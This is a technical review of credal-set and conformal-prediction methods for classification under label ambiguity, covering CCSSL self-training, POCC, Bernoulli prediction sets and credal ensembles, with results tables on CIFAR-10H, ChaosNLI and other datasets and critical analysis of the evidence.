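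3. Draw three or seven times as many unlabelled images. Alter each one slightly, for instance by mirroring it, and compute the network's class probabilities.
4. Compute each class's p-value from the scores of the calibration images, and divide the p-values by the largest one to get a credal label.
5. Distort the same image heavily and compute the network's prediction for the distorted version. The loss is the KL divergence from the nearest member of the credal label.
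6. Add the two losses and update the network.

Using two versions of each image is standard in self-training. It pushes the network to give the same answer for both, so its answer depends less on accidental details.

Lienen and colleagues tried two nonconformity scores. The first is the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of the class being scored. The second is that highest probability divided by the sum of the scored class's probability and a small constant. For the prediction (0.50, 0.42, 0.08), the differences are −0.08, 0.08 and 0.42. With a constant of 0.1, the ratios are 0.70, 0.96 and 2.78.

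### Accuracy with few labels and with many

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three random seeds. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and STL-10 contains larger photographs in 10 classes.

| Data, number of labels | FixMatch | CSSL | CCSSL, difference | CCSSL, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 87.1 ± 2.6 | 91.7 ± 4.8 | 90.1 ± 3.3 | 89.2 ± 2.6 |
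| CIFAR-10, 250 | 93.8 ± 1.0 | 94.6 ± 0.2 | 93.6 ± 0.2 | 94.3 ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 95.1 ± 0.2 | 95.4 ± 0.0 | 95.4 ± 0.1 | 95.5 ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 47.7 ± 1.9 | 52.5 ± 1.6 | 54.1 ± 2.0 | 53.5 ± 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 66.8 ± 0.3 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 69.3 ± 0.8 | 67.9 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 76.7 ± 0.2 | 77.6 ± 0.2 | 77.4 ± 0.2 | 77.7 ± 0.1 |
| SVHN, 40 | 86.3 ± 14.2 | 87.3 ± 5.7 | 86.5 ± 6.8 | 85.4 ± 7.7 |
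| SVHN, 250 | 96.2 ± 1.5 | 95.5 ± 1.6 | 95.7 ± 1.5 | 96.9 ± 0.2 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 97.3 ± 0.1 | 96.7 ± 0.8 | 97.0 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 0.4 |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 85.3 ± 0.9 | 85.1 ± 1.1 | 85.3 ± 0.8 | 85.7 ± 1.1 |

With the ratio score, CCSSL beat CSSL in seven of the ten settings, but three seeds are too few to establish most of these differences. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, CCSSL with the difference score beat CSSL by 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, CCSSL trailed by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 3.4. Two results for the difference score are much clearer. CCSSL beat CSSL by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels and trailed it by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 with 250. FlexMatch, a refinement of FixMatch that adapts its confidence threshold, reached 71.5% on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, more than any of the credal methods.

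The results with 40 labels are weak because setting images aside for calibration leaves fewer to learn from, and a small calibration set still gives coarse p-values. With ten calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Even a class that the network has rightly excluded keeps a possibility of at least 0.09, so the credal label never requires a probability above 0.91 for the top class.

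The largest gain came on EMNIST-ByClass, which contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes of very unequal size. With 250 labels, CSSL reached 50.0% and CCSSL with the difference score reached 59.2%, a gap of almost three standard errors. Lienen and colleagues attribute this to the cautious conformal labels, which keep rare classes possible, whereas CSSL commits too early to a frequent one. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, too, CSSL lost accuracy late in training while CCSSL kept improving. But CCSSL also drops the class frequencies and the prediction history, and gives each class its own degree. These changes could also matter here, and no experiment separates their effects from that of the conformal step.

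Calibration improved only slightly. With the ratio score, CCSSL had a lower ECE than CSSL in the same seven settings where it was more accurate, but usually by less than 0.01. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.347. If a network is right 53% of the time and has an ECE of 0.35 from overconfidence, its average confidence is about 88%.

An experiment on *knowledge graphs*, which are databases of facts that link pairs of entities, shows how much it can matter that calibration uses up labels. The task is to predict missing links. Lienen and colleagues first gave both CCSSL and plain self-training with hard labels 40% of the facts to learn from, and gave CCSSL another 40% for calibration. CCSSL did better on 14 of the 18 measures in their table. They then gave both methods labels for half of the facts. Plain self-training learned from all of these, while CCSSL used 30% of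 all facts for learning and 20% for calibration. This time plain self-training did better on all 18 measures, and in one case it ranked the right entity first 30% of the time, against 15% for CCSSL.

### Whether the guarantee survives training

Strong validity holds only for the first step of CCSSL's training, although Lienen and colleagues write that CCSSL can rely on it throughout. The ranking argument requires the network to treat the calibration images and a new image alike, which it does if it has never used the calibration images. After the first step, however, the network has learned from pseudo-labels that depend on the calibration scores, so the calibration images have influenced the network that scores them, even though they never enter the loss directly.

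The network trains on the unlabelled images but not on the calibration images, which is another reason the two sets differ. If a pseudo-label favours the wrong class, training raises the true class's nonconformity score for that image without a similar effect on the calibration images. The true class's p-value then falls, and the next credal label is more likely to exclude that class.

These effects could build up if the calibration set is a lucky draw. Suppose the network is right on 85% of images and the calibration set has ten. With probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, it classifies all ten correctly. Under the difference score, every class other than the top one then scores higher than all ten calibration images and gets a p-value of 1/11. Where the network is most confident, the credal label requires a probability of at least 0.91 for the top class, whether or not that class is correct.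 The guarantee in ordinary conformal prediction averages over lucky and unlucky calibration sets, but in CCSSL the network goes on to learn from these labels, and the same ten images supply the scores at every later step.

These effects may be small in practice, but we can't tell from the published error rates. Lienen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, then counted how often the true class of an unlabelled image had a degree at or below a given level.

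| Level | CSSL | CCSSL, difference | CCSSL, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.10 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

All the rates are below their levels, as strong validity requires, but so are those of CSSL, which has no validity guarantee. Both methods give the network's top class a degree of 1, so the true class can have a low degree only when the top class is wrong, which happened on about 6% of the test images. Almost any labels built from such an accurate network's predictions would meet the requirement at levels of 0.10 and 0.25. Lienen and colleagues caution that the rates are optimistic, because the calibration sets were small and the network had already trained on the unlabelled images.

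A better test would use the raw p-values, before division by the largest, on labelled images held out from both training and calibration. If the guarantee held, the true class would have a p-value of 0.25 or less for at most about 25% of these images. Recalibrating on fresh data after training would restore the guarantee for the finished network, but not for the pseudo-labels it learned from.

The choice of rescaling also affected accuracy. With the ratio score, raising only the largest p-value to 1 gave tighter labels but led to lower accuracy than division. Tightening labels without making them more accurate hurts training because the network learns their mistakes.

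### Projected and fixed targets

Pseudo-labels change as the network learns, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their form. Baaj and Marquis avoided this in 2026 by fixing the possibility distributions in advance. They trained two identical linear classifiers on the same possibilistic labels, one with the permitted distribution nearest to its current prediction as the target, and the other always with the centre of gravity of the credal set.

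The synthetic data have 20 classes, and the true class always has a degree of 1. The other classes get lower degrees, which decrease slightly the farther a class's typical example is from the input. A parameter sets the general level of these lower degrees, and a higher level makes the labels more ambiguous. The table gives accuracy on 3,000 test examples, averaged over ten runs, with the projected target first and the fixed target second.

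| Dimensions of the input | Training examples | Level 0.4 | Level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 91.2% / 86.9% | 93.9% / 80.3% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 92.8% / 92.9% | 94.9% / 91.6% |
| 150 | 200 | 79.3% / 67.6% | 87.0% / 53.4% |
| 150 | 1,000 | 91.9% / 86.6% | 93.5% / 81.5% |

The projected target did better than the fixed target in 35 of 36 settings, and the exception, in the second row, was practically a tie. Both classifiers usually fitted the training data well, so they differed mostly in how well they generalized. In one setting with 150 dimensions and 500 examples, the fixed target reached 99.7% on the training data but only 78.6% on the test data, while the projected target reached 99.0% and 91.9%.

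The comparison is controlled, but the fixed target is a weak baseline when the labels are ambiguous. At a level of 0.95, it gives the true class a probability of only about 0.11 and the next class 0.06. A classifier trained on it has to reproduce 20 small probabilities, mostly for wrong classes. With the projected target, the loss is zero once the predicted probabilities are in the right order and satisfy a few loose bounds.

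A stronger baseline, which Baaj and Marquis did not include in the synthetic experiment, would use the class with degree 1 as a hard label. That class is always the true one in these data, so the hard label would never be wrong. In the table, the projected target's accuracy rises with the level, which suggests that the labels are less ambiguous than they appear. Raising the degrees of the wrong classes never makes the true class harder to identify, but it relaxes the bounds on that class's probability, which probably reduces overfitting.

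In their second experiment, Baaj and Marquis used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which many annotators judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They encoded 2,489 training pairs with a fixed language model and trained a linear classifier on the encodings. They again compared the projected target with the centre of gravity, and added the raw vote shares as a third target. They conclude from the two experiments that projection can improve predictive performance.

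The ChaosNLI comparison is closer to practice but much less precise. With 314 test pairs, a measured accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, or 5.4 points on the 79 most ambiguous pairs. Comparing the classifiers on the same pairs reduces the standard error of their difference. But the ten runs use the same data split and differ only in their starting weights, so the spread between runs doesn't include the variation from sampling the test pairs.

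Another weakness of the labels is that their credal sets can exclude the annotators' own distribution. Baaj and Marquis compute degrees of possibility by dividing each vote count by the largest. For votes of 80, 15 and 5, the degrees are 1, 0.19 and 0.06, so the last two classes may have a total probability of at most 0.19, but they received 0.20 of the votes. Baaj and Marquis describe another transformation in the same paper that would give the degrees 1, 0.35 and 0.15, and its credal set always contains the vote shares.

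### Majority, vote shares or a credal set

POCC, the two-headed classifier of Wang and Chau, also learns from annotators' votes. They tested it on three image collections with ten random seeds each:

- CIFAR-10H, which Einbinder and colleagues also used, supplies the training images. The test set consists of 10,000 other images from CIFAR-10.
- MiceBone contains slices of scans of mouse bone in three classes, with four annotators.
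- TreeVersity contains photographs of plants in six classes, with at least three annotations for each image.

The baselines learned from the vote shares and, in a further experiment, from the majority class alone. One of them, decalibration, builds a credal set around a trained network without changing the network's own probabilities. Wang and Chau compute its accuracy and ECE from those probabilities, so its results show what ordinary training achieves with each kind of label. The table gives accuracy first and ECE second.

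| Data | Ordinary network, majority class | Ordinary network, vote shares | POCC, credal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 82.7%, 9.5% | 84.3%, 1.0% | 87.0%, 2.9% |
| MiceBone | 88.5%, 4.9% | 88.7%, 5.8% | 89.1%, 2.7% |
| TreeVersity | 85.9%, 8.5% | 86.9%, 2.3% | 86.2%, 2.5% |

The first two columns differ only in the label. On CIFAR-10H and TreeVersity, the vote shares raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points and removed most of the calibration error. On MiceBone, where four votes are too few to estimate the label distribution well, the vote shares made almost no difference. Keeping the annotators' disagreement as a precise distribution can thus bring a large benefit even without a credal set.

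Moving from vote shares to POCC raised accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10H but lowered it by 0.7 points on TreeVersity, and it improved the ECE only on MiceBone. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages five predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, had an accuracy of 85.6% and an ECE of 0.9% on CIFAR-10H. POCC was more accurate there but less well calibrated.

Even the gain in accuracy may not come from the credal label. The Laplace bridge baseline also starts from an ordinary network trained on the vote shares, then adds an approximate estimate of uncertainty. This step usually changes few of the predicted classes, yet the baseline reached 87.0% on CIFAR-10H, the same as POCC and 2.7 points more than the ordinary network in the table. Differences in implementation could explain a gap of that size. The ensemble baseline raises a similar doubt, because an average of five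 networks should be at least about as accurate as one of them, but on TreeVersity the ensemble reached only 75.7%, against 86.9% for the single network.

### Smoothing by half

Wang and Chau also trained POCC on smoothed labels, which shows where its calibration comes from. The baselines learned from the smoothed distribution, while POCC learned from the credal label built from that distribution. The table gives the ECE. The ordinary network's values again come from the decalibration baseline.

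| Smoothing | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | CIFAR-10, POCC | CIFAR-100, ordinary network | CIFAR-100, POCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.10 | 7.3% | 3.7% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 11.6% | 6.0% | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.20 | 16.0% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 2.7% |

The ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 93.9% throughout, so stronger smoothing only made it more underconfident. POCC's ECE was about half as large. This is expected from its design, because the pessimistic head is trained towards the smoothed probability of the labelled class and the optimistic head towards 1, so averaging them undoes half of the smoothing. On CIFAR-10, POCC with smoothing of 0.10 had practically the same ECE as the ordinary network with 0.05, and POCC with 0.20 nearly matched the ordinary network with 0.10. On CIFAR-100, POCC did better than halved smoothing would explain.

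The same pattern holds in *distillation*, where a trained network, the teacher, labels each image with a probability distribution. In their main experiment, Wang and Chau flattened these distributions by dividing the teacher's raw scores by 2.5. With a ResNet-20 teacher on CIFAR-100, the ordinary network then had an ECE of 27.8%, compared with 10.6% for POCC. Without the flattening, the ordinary network was better calibrated, with an ECE of 2.4% against POCC's 3.9%, but POCC was still more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.3%. POCC's averaging thus helps calibration when the labels are flatter than the true probabilities and can harm it slightly when they are about right.

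It is still unclear how much of this depends on the credal label. The ablations of Wang and Chau vary the uncertainty measure and the labels of the baselines but keep both heads and the credal label. A decisive experiment would train the same two-headed network on two precise labels. One head would learn the majority class, and the other would learn a distribution that gives this class its share of the votes and divides the rest equally. If both heads fit their labels perfectly, they would produce POCC's target outputs without a credal set. If they performed as well as POCC in practice, the benefit would come from averaging a sharp and a flat prediction. Training a single head on the credal label would test whether the label helps without the second head.

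### A score that depends on the competition

Wang and Chau summarize their results with a *balanced quality score*, which averages accuracy, calibration and a measure of selective prediction. The selective prediction measure is the classifier's average accuracy on the remaining cases as it declines to classify more and more of the data. Before averaging, they rescale each measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. POCC had the highest average score on all three annotator data sets and in most other settings.

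The rescaling makes each method's score depend on the other methods in the comparison. For the average results on CIFAR-10H, the formula gives POCC 0.91, the ensemble 0.82 and dropout 0.74. If we leave out the three baselines with the highest ECE, the calibration scale runs from 0.9% to 4.3% instead of from 0.9% to 9.5%. Dropout then overtakes the ensemble, with 0.75 against 0.64. POCC still ranks first with 0.80, but its lead over the second-best method shrinks from 0.09 to 0.05.

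The score also weights the measures against each other. On CIFAR-10 with smoothing of 0.05, accuracy ranged from 93.4% to 95.5% and the ECE from 1.5% to 29.9%, so two points of accuracy counted about as much as 28 points of calibration error. Accuracy counts a second time through the selective prediction measure, because a more accurate classifier tends to be more accurate on the cases it keeps. A user who needs reliable probabilities on CIFAR-10H would choose dropout despite its lower score.

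### Familiar test data

These experiments measure accuracy and ECE on data similar to the training data. Wang and Chau train on one part of CIFAR-10 and test on another, and they split MiceBone and TreeVersity at random. Baaj and Marquis generate their synthetic test examples by the same procedure as the training examples. A network can do well on such tests by relying on the camera, the background or the habits of one group of annotators, and a credal label contains no information that would discourage this.

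In most of these experiments, each test example also has a single label. Accuracy and ECE then measure whether the top class matches that label and whether its probability is about right on average. If annotators split evenly between "implies" and "neither", a classifier that gives "neither" a probability of 0.5 and one that gives it 0.05 can get the same scores. Detecting the difference requires test examples that many people have labelled.

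## Tests on data with many annotators: whether predicted sets contain the true label distribution

ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H are the two best-known datasets in which many people labelled each item. ChaosNLI contains sentence pairs on which five earlier annotators had disagreed, with judgments from 100 new people for each pair. CIFAR-10H adds 511,400 labels from 2,571 people to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Hofman and colleagues also use a version of MiceBone with about 15 labels per image, more than in the training experiments.

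| Data | Items | Classes | Labels per item | Standard error of a share of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (two of its three parts) | 3,113 | 3 | 100 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 10 | about 51 | 0.07 |
| MiceBone | 7,240 | 3 | about 15 | 0.13 |

Sampling error is a particular problem for rare answers. If 2% of people would choose a class, the chance that no annotator chooses it is 36% with 51 annotators and 74% with 15. When no annotator chooses it, its recorded share is exactly zero, which a neural network's probabilities approach but never reach.

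Collecting more votes does not remove mistakes that most annotators share. Hofman and colleagues set this problem aside by treating annotation as part of the process that generates the data, so the target is the distribution of answers people would give. Of the two main collections, ChaosNLI consists of disputed cases, whereas most CIFAR-10H images are easy.

### What single labels cannot reveal

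Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 and 2023 that a learner cannot estimate epistemic uncertainty without bias from data with one label per item. Their results concern *second-order distributions*, which assign probabilities to candidate label distributions.

Two second-order distributions can represent different kinds of uncertainty and still give a single label the same probability, because that probability depends only on the average of the candidate distributions. For a blurred photograph, one second-order distribution might give equal weight to "certainly a cat" and "certainly a dog", which is purely epistemic uncertainty. Another might put all its weight on an even split between cat and dog, which is purely aleatoric uncertainty. Both give the label "cat" a probability of 0.5.

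Changing the training loss does not solve the problem. A loss that depends only on the average distribution cannot distinguish the two cases. A loss that averages the candidates' losses is lowest when all the weight is on the best candidate, so the network learns to output no epistemic uncertainty, however few examples it has seen. A penalty can force the network to spread its weight, but then the strength of the penalty determines the amount of epistemic uncertainty predicted.

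A second label for the same photograph would help distinguish the two cases, because the labels would always agree in the first and agree half the time in the second. In their 2024 paper on credal sets, Javanmardi and colleagues therefore assume that every training example comes with a label distribution. They note that the impossibility results apply to second-order distributions, and that the situation for credal predictors is "still less clear".

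### Conformal prediction for whole distributions

Their *conformalized credal set predictor* applies split conformal prediction to label distributions instead of classes.

A network learns to predict the label distribution. The nonconformity score can be, for example, the distance between the predicted and recorded distributions. The calibration scores determine the threshold in the usual way. For a new input, the credal set contains every distribution whose score is at most the threshold.

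A simple choice of distance is total variation, the amount of probability that must move between classes to turn one distribution into the other. If the threshold is 0.15 and the prediction is (0.50, 0.42, 0.08), the credal set contains every distribution with cat between 0.35 and 0.65, dog between 0.27 and 0.57, and fox between 0 and 0.23. This set is a hexagon that the edge of the triangle cuts off on one side, much like the credal label in the opening example.

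If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, including their label distributions, the credal set contains the new label distribution with probability at least 1 − α. The proof is the usual ranking argument. Rescaled p-values lack this guarantee, and in the example with two kinds of input they excluded the true distribution even though the model was perfect. With this method, a perfect model would have distances of zero, so each credal set would shrink to the true distribution.

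The guarantee is still marginal, so coverage can be much lower for disputed images than for easy ones.

Javanmardi and colleagues test three other scores based on a single predicted distribution:

- The KL divergence of the label distribution from the prediction.
- The Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the classes are.
- One minus the inner product, which multiplies the two probabilities of each class and adds up the products.

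Their fifth score is based on likelihood. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a standard second-order distribution whose parameters set its centre and spread. The score of a label distribution is one minus the ratio of its density to the highest density in the triangle.

Javanmardi and colleagues tested all five scores on ChaosNLI. A language model already trained on similar sentence pairs encoded the text, and a small network learned from the encodings. In each of ten runs, they used 500 pairs for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training. Average coverage of the recorded vote shares matched or exceeded the target. The theorem guarantees this for any score, so the test mainly confirms that the method works as designed. The scores differ in the size and shape of the sets they produce. Because the sets have no simple formula, Javanmardi and colleagues measure size as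 the fraction of the triangle that a set occupies, using a grid of about 20,000 distributions, which is practical only for a few classes.

### One radius for every input

With a distance score, every credal set has the same radius because one threshold applies to all inputs. The measured size still varies, but only because the triangle's boundary cuts off part of some sets. A hexagon with a radius of 0.1 covers 6% of the triangle when centred on the uniform distribution, but only 1% when centred on a corner.

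The size of the credal set therefore depends on how evenly the network spreads its prediction, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph unlike anything in its training data, the credal set is among the smallest it can produce. In this case, a small credal set doesn't indicate low epistemic uncertainty, although it is usually read that way.

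The likelihood score does allow credal sets of different widths. For example, with two classes, the Dirichlet distributions with parameters (6, 6) and (51, 51) are both centred on an even split. If the threshold admits every distribution with at least a fifth of the highest density, the probability of class 1 ranges from 0.24 to 0.76 in the first credal set and from 0.41 to 0.59 in the second. Whether the wider set belongs to the input with more epistemic uncertainty depends on how well the network has learned the spread, but the coverage guarantee holds either way.

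### When the recorded distributions are noisy

The theorem applies only to the recorded distributions, not the underlying true ones. Javanmardi and colleagues expect the sets to contain the true distributions at least as often as the recorded ones, because noise tends to move the recorded distributions away from the prediction, which raises the threshold.

The tests used synthetic data with known label distributions and 3 to 10 classes, with 1, 5, 10 or 100 labels drawn per input. The sets based on total variation reached the 90% target for coverage of the true distributions in almost all settings, even with one label per input. The threshold fell as the number of labels per input rose.

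Calibrating with one label per example can produce very large credal sets. The total variation distance between a prediction and a single class is one minus the predicted probability of that class, which is the score used in ordinary conformal prediction. The threshold in the first worked example was 0.60. A credal set with that radius around (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) excludes only distributions that give class 3 a probability above 0.68, so it covers about 90% of the triangle of possible distributions. Such a set will usually contain the true distribution, but it does little to narrow down where that distribution lies.

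To get a formal guarantee, Javanmardi and colleagues assume that, for every input, the noise changes the score by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The user then calibrates at the stricter error rate (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adds ε to the threshold. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stricter rate is 0.053.

A milder correction is enough. An input is bad if its true distribution scores at least ε above the threshold. The recorded distribution of a bad input can score below the threshold only if the noise moves the score by more than ε, which happens with probability at most δ. The credal sets therefore miss the recorded distribution for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the bad inputs. If they miss it for at most a fraction α(1 − δ) of all inputs, at most a fraction α can be bad. In the example, this means calibrating at 0.095 instead of 0.053.

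The larger problem is ε. For three classes and 100 votes, the recorded distribution can differ from the true one by about 0.11 in total variation at the 95% level. Adding this to a radius of 0.15 triples the area of a hexagonal credal set in the middle of the triangle, from 14% to 41% of the triangle's area. With ten votes, ε would be about 0.35, and the credal sets would be nearly useless. Javanmardi and colleagues regard choosing ε and δ for real data as an open problem.

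### Regions bounded by a straight line

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues start from the *plausibility regions* that Stutz and colleagues introduced in 2023 for data without a clear true class. The score of a label distribution is the average of the ordinary class scores, weighted by that distribution. If the class score is one minus the predicted probability, this average is the inner-product score again.

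For the prediction (0.50, 0.42, 0.08), the class scores are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.92. If the threshold is 0.60, the region contains every distribution (q₁, q₂, q₃) with

0.50 q₁ + 0.58 q₂ + 0.92 q₃ ≤ 0.60.

This condition cuts the triangle along a straight line, so the region is convex and counts as a credal set. It contains "certainly class 1", "certainly class 2" and every mixture of the two, so it leaves the division between these classes completely open. Class 3 is improbable throughout the region, with a probability of at most 0.24 if the rest is on class 1 and at most 0.06 if the rest is on class 2.

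The shape has two drawbacks. First, a weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the class with the lowest score, so every nonempty region contains the corner of the network's top class. The lowest entropy in the region is therefore always zero, as with consonant credal sets. Second, if the network predicts 1/3 for each class, every label distribution scores 0.667, so the region is empty at a threshold of 0.60 and covers the whole triangle at 0.67.

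Caprio, Stutz and colleagues convert a region into a set of classes using the imprecise highest density region, the smallest set of classes whose total probability is at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the region. If the region contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the true class with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ). For example, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.0526 give 90%.

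A simpler approach would take the most probable classes of each distribution in the region until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, then pool the classes from all the distributions. The pooled set also has a probability of at least 1 − δ under every distribution, so it is never smaller than the imprecise highest density region, but it can be larger. Suppose 1 − δ is 0.8 and the region is the line segment from (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.70, 0.10, 0.20). The first endpoint contributes classes 1 and 2, and the second contributes classes 1 and 3, so the pooled set has all three. But classes 1 and 2 alone have a probability of at least 0.8 everywhere on the segment, so they form the imprecise highest density region.

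Caprio, Stutz and colleagues compare the efficiency of their label sets with that of the sets from Stutz and colleagues. For CIFAR-10H they keep only three of the ten classes, so set sizes can differ only a little. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about problems with many classes.

### The smallest sets that cover every candidate

Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the prediction sets smaller still by allowing random choices. They call an input's credal set *valid* if it contains the true label distribution. Given one, they look for the smallest prediction set that contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α under every distribution in the credal set. Since the true distribution is one of these, the prediction set has conditional coverage for that input.

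Their *Bernoulli prediction sets* include each class k with its own probability bₖ. The expected set size is the sum of these probabilities, and the coverage under a distribution q is the sum of bₖqₖ. If the credal set has finitely many corners, requiring coverage of at least 1 − α at each corner guarantees it for every member, because each member is a mixture of corners and its coverage is the same mixture of their coverages. Minimizing the expected size under these conditions is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

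Suppose α is 0.2 and the credal set is the segment from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The midpoint is (0.55, 0.25, 0.2).

| Method | Probability of including classes 1, 2, 3 | Expected size | Coverage at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top classes of the midpoint | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| Smallest fixed set | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Bernoulli prediction set | 1, 0.43, 0.71 | 2.14 | 0.8 and 0.8 |

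Adding classes in order of their average probability gives too little coverage if the second distribution is the true one. A fixed set must contain all three classes, since neither classes 1 and 2 nor classes 1 and 3 have a total probability of at least 0.8 under both distributions. Random inclusion achieves the required coverage under both distributions with 2.14 classes on average.

The smallest fixed set is an imprecise highest density region, and finding it is computationally hard when the credal set has many corners. If the credal set is a single distribution, the Bernoulli set reduces to *adaptive prediction sets* (APS), which add classes from the most probable down and include the last one at random. The disadvantage of random inclusion is that two people with the same photograph and model may get different sets. In the example, the set sometimes contains only class 1, whose probability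 is at most 0.6.

### When the credal set may be invalid

Nobody can normally check whether a credal set is valid, so Javanmardi and colleagues provide a fallback. They replace the required coverage 1 − α in the linear program with an adjustable level λ. They then use a calibration set with ordinary labels to find the lowest λ at which the true classes are included with an average probability of about 1 − α. This step is meant to guarantee marginal coverage. It uses *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal prediction to losses other than missing the true class.

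The guarantee is not fully proven, because the theorem behind conformal risk control assumes that raising λ never lowers the inclusion probability of the true class, and the linear program can violate this. For example, for a credal set with corners (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.42, 0.25, 0.30, 0.03), the optimal inclusion probabilities are 1, 0.34, 0.81 and 0 at λ = 0.75. At λ = 0.80 they are 1, 0.63, 0.74 and 0, so the probability of including class 3 falls. The effect is probably small in practice, since measured marginal coverage was close to the target.

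Calibration can also lower λ below 1 − α. Inputs with valid credal sets then lose their conditional coverage, because the method compensates for excess coverage elsewhere. Javanmardi and colleagues suggest a cautious alternative that uses the higher of the calibrated level and 1 − α.

### Bernoulli sets on CIFAR-10H

Javanmardi and colleagues combined the Bernoulli sets with the conformalized credal predictor. They trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10, used a tenth of the CIFAR-10H images to set the radius of the credal sets and another tenth to calibrate λ for a target coverage of 90%, and tested on the rest. The "nominal" methods in the table skip calibrating λ and use 0.9 directly. Each column gives the intended validity rate of the credal sets, and each entry shows the average coverage of the annotators' distributions, followed by the set size.

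| Method | 90% valid | 80% valid | 70% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, nominal | 98.7%, 7.28 | 97.4%, 4.15 | 92.3%, 1.24 |
| Bernoulli, calibrated | 87.1%, 1.13 | 87.1%, 1.11 | 87.1%, 1.10 |
| APS, calibrated | 87.1%, 1.09 | 87.1%, 1.09 | 87.1%, 1.09 |

The sets contain more than seven of the ten classes because every image gets the same radius, and the few images on which the network's prediction is far from the annotators' labels determine that radius. If the network gives the top class a probability of nearly 1 and the radius is r, the credal set allows any other class a probability of up to r. To keep 90% coverage for every distribution in the credal set, the Bernoulli set must include each of the other nine classes with probability 1 − 0.1/r. A radius of 0.33 therefore gives an expected size of 7.3, even for an image on which all annotators agree. At a radius of 0.1 or less, the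 top class alone is enough.

The calibrated Bernoulli sets are slightly larger than the APS sets and have the same coverage of the annotators' distributions. Javanmardi and colleagues call this measure conditional coverage, but it is an average over images. It equals the chance that the set for a random image contains a random annotator's answer, so it can't show whether coverage varies between images. Coverage is below 90% because λ was calibrated on the original CIFAR-10 labels, which a random annotator sometimes disagrees with.

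A more informative test groups the images by epistemic uncertainty, measured by how much five networks disagree, and compares the lowest coverage in any group. On CIFAR-10, the calibrated Bernoulli sets built from the five networks' predictions covered 83.7% of the original labels in the worst group, compared with 77.1% for APS. The Bernoulli sets were also larger, with 1.21 classes on average compared with 1.09 for APS. With Monte Carlo dropout or a network that predicts a Dirichlet distribution, the two methods had almost the same worst-group coverage. On CIFAR-100, neither method was consistently better. Using the disagreement between networks can make coverage more even, but the benefit depends on the model and the data.

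### Ensembles that miss the annotators' distribution

Most credal predictors have no conformal step. Hofman and colleagues tested three that train ten networks and build a credal set from their predictions:

- *Credal ensembling* uses all mixtures of the ten predictions.
- The *credal wrapper* uses the range between the lowest and the highest predicted probability of each class.
- *Credal relative likelihood* stops the networks at different stages of training, so that some fit the data less closely than others.

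The first number in the table is the proportion of test images for which the recorded share of every class lies between its lowest and highest predictions, with a tolerance of 0.005. The second is the average width of that range. QualityMRI has two classes of medical scan quality, and Synthetic has six classes of coloured shapes.

| Data | Credal ensembling | Credal wrapper | Credal relative likelihood |
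|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | 3.6%, 0.12 | 2.9%, 0.14 | 4.5%, 0.16 |
| QualityMRI | 26.7%, 0.13 | 23.3%, 0.13 | 83.3%, 0.67 |
| Synthetic | 30.5%, 0.12 | 29.6%, 0.12 | 8.4%, 0.09 |

On MiceBone, all three methods miss the recorded distribution more than 95% of the time, partly because it comes from a limited number of votes. With 15 votes, the recorded share of a class whose true share is one half has a standard error of 0.13, so a predicted range 0.12 wide would often miss the recorded share even if it were centred on the true one. If all 15 annotators agree, the recorded distribution is a corner of the triangle, and the predicted set can contain it only if at least one network gives the chosen class a probability of 0.995 or more.

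But sampling error cannot explain everything. The ten networks' average prediction differs from the recorded distribution by 0.22 in total variation, whereas sampling 15 votes would produce an average difference of at most about 0.15. The networks' predictions are much closer to one another than to the annotators' labels, so the spread among them understates their error.

The one high coverage rate, 83.3% on QualityMRI, comes from ranges that span two thirds of all possible values. It also has a standard error of about five percentage points, because the test set has only about 60 scans. On CIFAR-10H, where Hofman and colleagues compare more methods, higher coverage likewise goes with larger credal sets. Neither coverage nor efficiency is meaningful alone, since the set of all distributions has perfect coverage and a single distribution has perfect efficiency.

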